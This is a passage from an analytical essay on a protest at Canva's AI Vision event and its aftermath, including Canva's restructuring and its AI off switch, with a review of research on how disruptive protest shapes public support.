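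With so many participants, a large distraction effect would almost certainly have shown up. But the experiments measured what people said shortly after reading a few headlines. A person can worry about two things at once more easily than a newspaper can lead with both, or a minister can get bills on both through Parliament in the same week. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

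It is unclear which complaint brings more people onto the street. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the messages were about things close to home, such as jobs, relationships and mental health. It argues that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot easily connect human extinction to their own lives. This would favour Pull the Plug's usual emphasis on present harms. However, the study predates Coxon's resignation, after which PauseAI reportedly gained tens of thousands of sign-ups in days. Extinction can evidently mobilise people when somebody from inside a leading company raises the alarm, but it is too early to know how many will stay.

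The February march showed how the two complaints can compete. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, written by a marcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, says that a "generic lefty anti-big-tech" mood drowned out the few mentions of extinction. *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, by another marcher, sayyesdono, makes almost the opposite complaint, that the speakers' "doomer" language amounts to hype for the AI companies and is "the worst possible popular front". Both heard the same speeches, and whether a speaker talked about nuclear power or superintelligence, one of them would have preferred another subject.

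They also disagree about what AI is. People who warn about extinction assume that AI will become enormously capable. Many people who dislike generated pictures think AI is overrated and mostly good for memes, and they hear the warning as an advertisement. An illustrator can object to the copying of her work without settling this, and someone who fears extinction may dislike the pictures too. But a speaker who tries to please both audiences has to say both that AI is dangerously powerful and that it produces rubbish.

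They can agree more easily on some remedies than on others. Jones complains that AI companies keep their training data secret and cannot explain how their models work. Disclosing the data would help the illustrator find out whether a company had copied her fox, and help outside researchers understand what a dangerous model had learned. A pause in frontier development, however, would not affect the image generators that already exist.

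Working together may also drive away committed supporters, a risk that surveys of the general public cannot measure. The marcher who thought extinction had been overshadowed still felt broadly positive about PauseAI and might go to another of its protests, "but probably not if they jointly organize it with some other group I dislike".

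## What followed the protest, and what disruptive protest can achieve

In the three months after AI Vision, Canva reorganised its workforce and gave users a way to hide most of its AI tools. Canva had reasons besides the protest for both decisions, and most of those reasons predate September. Campaigners might still credit the protest with the option to hide AI tools, since some people at the February march had wanted to hide AI buttons in other apps.

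### The restructuring of 4 November

On 4 November Perkins announced the restructuring in a note to staff, which the company also published. The changes affect 1,271 people, or 22% of the workforce. That figure includes people who will change roles or whom Canva will ask to relocate, as Stan reported in *‘The hardest moment in our thirteen-year history’* (2026), so the number of job losses could be far below 1,271. Many headlines nevertheless called the changes job cuts. Information Age's *Canva cuts jobs in major restructure affecting 1,200 staff* (2026) reports that Canva would not confirm how many people will lose their jobs.

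Perkins wrote that Canva's growth had slowed for the first time in a decade and that "small changes won't be enough". She wanted to "refound" the company around small teams that make their own decisions. Canva is merging its product, growth and platform teams, removing layers of management and replacing narrow specialist jobs with broader ones. It will base more of its product teams in Sydney and expects most hybrid staff in the office two to three days a week from January 2027.

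People who leave get at least six months' salary, keep their laptops and can apply for $10,000 grants to start businesses. The six months include whatever the law already requires, so the offer adds more in countries with little statutory redundancy pay. Hinchliffe reported that Perkins won praise on LinkedIn for the terms and for her candour.

The Information's *Canva Lays Off Workers After AI Rollout Problems* describes these as the company's first job cuts since 2013. That can only be true of company-wide cuts, because Canva let technical writers go in 2025 and reportedly cut more than 30 finance jobs earlier in 2026, according to Information Age.

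### Whether AI caused the cuts

Perkins did not name AI as a cause, but she wrote that "new technology", which almost certainly meant AI, was changing what people can create and what they expect from the products they use. A Bloomberg report, published by Deccan Chronicle as *Canva Announces Layoffs, Job Changes for About 22% of Workforce* (2026), was more direct and begins by presenting AI as the force behind the overhaul.

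People can lose their jobs because AI does their work or because it damages their employer's business. At Canva, the evidence of damage to the business is stronger. Hinchliffe explains that users now demand AI features, which are expensive to run, and can use other AI tools to make what they once made in Canva. There is also some evidence that AI is doing employees' work, including the technical writers' documentation, and according to Information Age, AI tools are changing the skills the company needs. But nobody outside Canva can tell how many of the 1,271 jobs changed because AI was doing the work, so it would be wrong to count them all as jobs that AI took over.

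A Canva employee who loses their job because customers have moved to ChatGPT is in a similar position to an illustrator whose clients have moved to an image generator. In both cases the customers found something cheaper or easier. But the employee leaves with half a year's pay, while a freelance illustrator gets nothing when a client leaves.

The protest almost certainly had no part in the restructuring. By July, Obrecht had sent colleagues a note saying that Anthropic had made 73 releases in 52 days, with an image showing that it had about half as many staff as Canva. Capital Brief reported that he deleted the note within hours, but employees had already begun to worry about layoffs. A spokesperson then said that none were planned. In August Canva cut its growth forecast, and the company and two of its investors lowered its valuation, according to Stan. By then, Weinberg's *Canva Hits AI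 Speedbump on Costs, ChatGPT Competition* had identified the same two pressures that Hinchliffe described in November. Perkins wrote that she had decided after "months of thinking", and the protest had taken place only seven weeks earlier. The activists also weren't asking Canva to dismiss anyone.

### What the off switch does

On 19 November Canva introduced two controls for people with free and Pro accounts. TecStudio's *Canva libera controles para ocultar recursos de IA generativa* (2026) explains that a user can turn off "Enable generative AI features" in the permissions section of the settings. Canva then hides its generative AI tools throughout the software. According to gen-ai.news' *Canva Adds Toggle to Disable Generative AI Features* (2026), these include Magic Expand, which extends a photo beyond its original edges, and image generation through Canva's chatbot.

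The other control, in a different part of the settings, reduces how much AI-generated material Canva shows in a user's library searches and recommendations. It does not alter designs she has already made. Both controls are free, and she can reverse them at any time.

Some AI tools stay on, including Background Remover, which cuts the subject out of a photo, and Magic Grab, which lets a user move an object within a photo. Canva says these tools do not create new content. gen-ai.news objects that they also rely on trained models to identify which pixels belong to the object, so Canva's distinction is partly a matter of definition. Magic Grab is harder to classify because if somebody moves a bottle and the software paints in the table behind it, that patch of table was not in the original photo.

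Even so, the line makes sense for most users. Few illustrators were ever hired to cut out backgrounds, while a generated picture can replace a commission. Canva also does not add an AI label to a file's metadata, the hidden information stored with it, when somebody uses only these editing tools. That helps a designer who has promised a client that nothing in the picture is AI-generated.

The library setting also lets some generated pictures through. Punto Informatico's *Canva fa un passo indietro sull'AI*, whose author tried the controls, says the setting limits AI content but does not exclude all of it. Collins (2026), in *You can now turn off AI content and features on Canva*, also warns that the filter is not fully accurate. One likely reason is that Canva cannot always tell how a picture was made. It knows which items it generated itself, but for the rest it has to rely on contributors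 obeying its ban on AI-generated uploads, or on detection software that makes mistakes.

In its explanation of the library setting, Canva says that a small part of the library is its own AI-generated content, such as abstract backgrounds and illustrated graphics. Canva bars contributors from uploading AI-generated images but adds some itself, and these appear in the same searches as the work that earns contributors royalties. If many users chose to see less AI content, contributors might regain some of those royalties, but users have to find the setting first, and most people don't change default settings.

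The controls address less of what the activists complained about than the phrase "AI off switch" suggests. Canva handles consent to AI training through separate settings, so hiding the image generator does not withdraw an illustrator's work from training. The controls also give no say or payment to an artist outside Canva whose picture of a fox was copied by a crawler years ago, and they have no bearing on whether AI causes human extinction.

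### The rally in November and the march in December

PauseAI reportedly held a rally on 21 November, and campaigners planned another March Against the Machines for 5 December. No reliable account is yet available of who organised the march, what the speakers demanded or how many people came to either event. Estimates for the February march varied widely, so a single early figure for December would be weak evidence of turnout.

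Even if a much larger crowd turned out later, it would be hard to attribute the increase to the Canva protest, because far more people had heard about Coxon's resignation in the same month.

The organisers apparently planned to follow the march with a discussion of a citizens' assembly on AI. It is unclear who ran the assembly, how they chose its members and what the members decided. The choice of members matters most, because volunteers, like those at the church discussion in February, would mainly represent people who already worry about AI.

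### Whether the protest led to the off switch

Canva introduced the switch about nine weeks after the likely date of the London event. That order of events is compatible with the protest having caused it, but also with the protest having made no difference. Several kinds of evidence would help to show influence:

- a statement from Canva, or from someone who worked on the switch, that the protest was a reason for it
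- a release plan showing that Canva added the switch or brought it forward after the event
- a request for such a switch from the activists, followed by a meeting or correspondence with the company
- a change that matched what the activists had complained about, such as new rules on training data

No evidence of the first three kinds has emerged, and the switch does not fit the last. People protesting about exploitation and extinction would more naturally ask a company to pay artists or stop buying frontier models than ask it to hide buttons.

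Canva said it made the change because users wanted an easier way to find material made by people, according to TecStudio. In a statement that Punto Informatico quotes, the company said it was still excited about AI but knew there was something special in the time and care people put into making something of their own. This explanation doesn't rule out the protest's influence, since a company has an obvious reason to credit its customers rather than hecklers. But there is independent evidence of the demand. In November, The New York Times told freelance photographers not to install the latest version of Photoshop because its AI features can label photos as AI-generated without the photographers' knowledge, as gen-ai.news also reported. Professionals evidently had practical reasons to want software without generative AI, whatever they thought of the activists.

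Before November, Canva already let administrators of business, team and education accounts manage generative AI, and it then extended similar controls to individual users. Extending a feature is easier than designing one, so nine weeks would have been long enough to do it in response to the protest. But the earlier controls show that Canva didn't need a protest to think of the idea.

Procreate, which makes a popular drawing app, promised in August 2024 to keep generative AI out of its products. In October 2025, Pinterest began letting users see fewer AI-generated pictures. Canva had just launched ProSuite to win over professional designers, many of whom dislike generative AI, so it would have had reason to offer them something similar.

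Saving money is a weaker explanation. Canva pays for every AI request, so it saves a little whenever somebody stops using the tools. But the people who turn them off probably seldom used them, and a company that mainly wanted to save money would have turned them off by default.

The more likely Canva was to introduce the switch anyway, the less the timing suggests that the protest caused it. To use invented numbers, if Canva had an 80% chance of introducing the switch by the end of the year without the protest, and the protest raised this to 82%, then, given that the switch appeared, there is only about a one in forty chance that the protest made the difference. If the protest instead raised the chance from 10% to 50%, it probably did make the difference. The user requests, the existing controls and the moves by other companies all suggest that Canva's situation was closer to the 80% case.

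The protest may have added slightly to the pressure Canva already felt, though nobody can measure how much without access to the company's internal discussions. *Design software Canva's latest advance is an 'AI off' switch* (Foley, 2026) treats the switch as a belated recognition of the backlash against AI. That backlash includes complaints to customer support, cancelled subscriptions, petitions and angry posts by thousands of people, and the activists at AI Vision were a small part of it.

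### What experiments have found about disruptive protest

The Canva case can't show whether disruptive protest works in general, but social scientists have tested how people react to it. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments for *The activist's dilemma* (2020). They presented some participants with a moderate protest, such as a peaceful march, and others with an extreme one, such as a highway blockade or vandalism. The protesters' causes included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump.

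In all six experiments, participants who learned of the extreme protest supported the movement less than those who learned of the moderate one. In five of the six, they also supported the cause itself less. People's existing politics made little difference. Feinberg and his colleagues attributed the effect to participants identifying less with the activists. Participants thought the extreme actions were immoral, felt less connected to the activists and no longer saw them as people like themselves.

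The dilemma in the title is that the actions that put people off are often the ones that attract attention and pressure institutions. An orderly march may offend nobody but also go unnoticed, and a group nobody has heard of has little support to lose. Every participant in the experiments heard about the protest, so the experiments measured only the loss of support.

A disruptive group may also help its more moderate allies, which researchers call a positive radical flank effect. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this with 2,772 people in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), using one experiment on animal rights and another on climate. They described the same moderate group to every participant but varied the description of another group in the movement. When the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants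 saw the moderate group as more reasonable by comparison and supported it more.

Only radical tactics had this effect, not radical demands. For AI campaigners, this suggests that warning of human extinction will not by itself make people who ask for copyright reform look moderate, but using more disruptive tactics than theirs might.

Markus Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues looked for the same effect outside an experiment. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic on several days. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024) uses surveys of 1,415 people in Britain before and after the campaign. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional environmental group, and to support it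 more. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to 53%.

In a sample of that size, the rise amounts to roughly 40 people. The study also had no comparison group of people who had not heard the news, and a United Nations climate summit began in Egypt that same week. Coverage of the summit could have raised support for environmental groups on its own. The link with individual people's awareness makes this less likely, but people who followed the news closely would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and the summit. The study is good evidence that a very unpopular tactic did not reduce support for a moderate ally, but weaker evidence that it increased that support.

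These results are compatible with Feinberg's because the two concern different groups. An extreme protest can reduce support for the people who carry it out and still benefit others in the movement. Pull the Plug is in an awkward position because it marches peacefully for citizens' assemblies, but its activists also interrupted an event. It would itself lose any support that disruption drove away, while an ally that stuck to legal protest would be better placed to benefit.

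### From a blocked motorway to an interrupted event

None of these studies was about AI. A motorway blockade makes thousands of people late for work or hospital appointments, though most of them have no influence over oil policy. Interrupting a corporate event usually delays an audience by a few minutes. Many of the people at AI Vision were also more closely connected to the complaint, because they buy AI tools or decide how an organisation uses them. If people turn against extreme protest because they think it immoral, they will probably mind a brief interruption much less.

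The benefits should be smaller too. Simpson and his colleagues found that moderate groups gain support when another group's tactics look radical, but shouting during a talk is much milder than destroying property and may not be enough to make PauseAI look moderate by comparison.

The effects on public opinion also depend on people hearing about the protest, and hardly anyone seems to have heard about this one. Suppose 1,000 people were in the hall in London. Britain has about 55 million adults, so if Ostarek and his colleagues had repeated their survey after AI Vision, they would have had less than a 3% chance of reaching anyone who had been there. The interruption can't have noticeably changed national opinion without press coverage or a widely shared video, whatever its effect on the people in the room.

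As well as appealing to the public, activists can try to influence a company directly by worrying its investors, customers or staff. In *Social Movements as Extra-Institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007), Brayden King and Sarah Soule measured how share prices reacted to protests against American corporations between 1962 and 1990. Protests hurt a company's shares more when they received more media coverage and when they concerned groups the company depends on, such as workers or consumers.

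Canva depends on creative workers, because it needs contributors to fill its library and designers to buy ProSuite. The complaint about exploitation can therefore put more pressure on the company than the complaint about extinction, which concerns everyone but no group of Canva's customers or suppliers in particular. However, the protest did badly on media coverage. Canva's shares also do not trade on a stock exchange, so bad publicity cannot push down a daily share price. Its plan to go public in 2027 could make it more sensitive to publicity, because new investors will look for anything that might put customers off.

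The protests against Microsoft are a closer comparison than motorway protests. The No Azure for Apartheid campaign interrupted several of the company's events in 2025. That September, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, attributed the decision to a review that began after the Guardian reported that the Israeli military was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers.

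The campaign may still have mattered, since it had kept the subject in front of Microsoft's staff and managers for more than a year, but its influence is hard to separate from that of the newspaper investigation. Unlike the protest at AI Vision, the campaign had supporters inside the company, a demand that Microsoft could meet by ending particular contracts, and repeated actions that reporters covered. A single interruption at Canva, with two complaints and almost no publicity, was much less likely to change what the company did.
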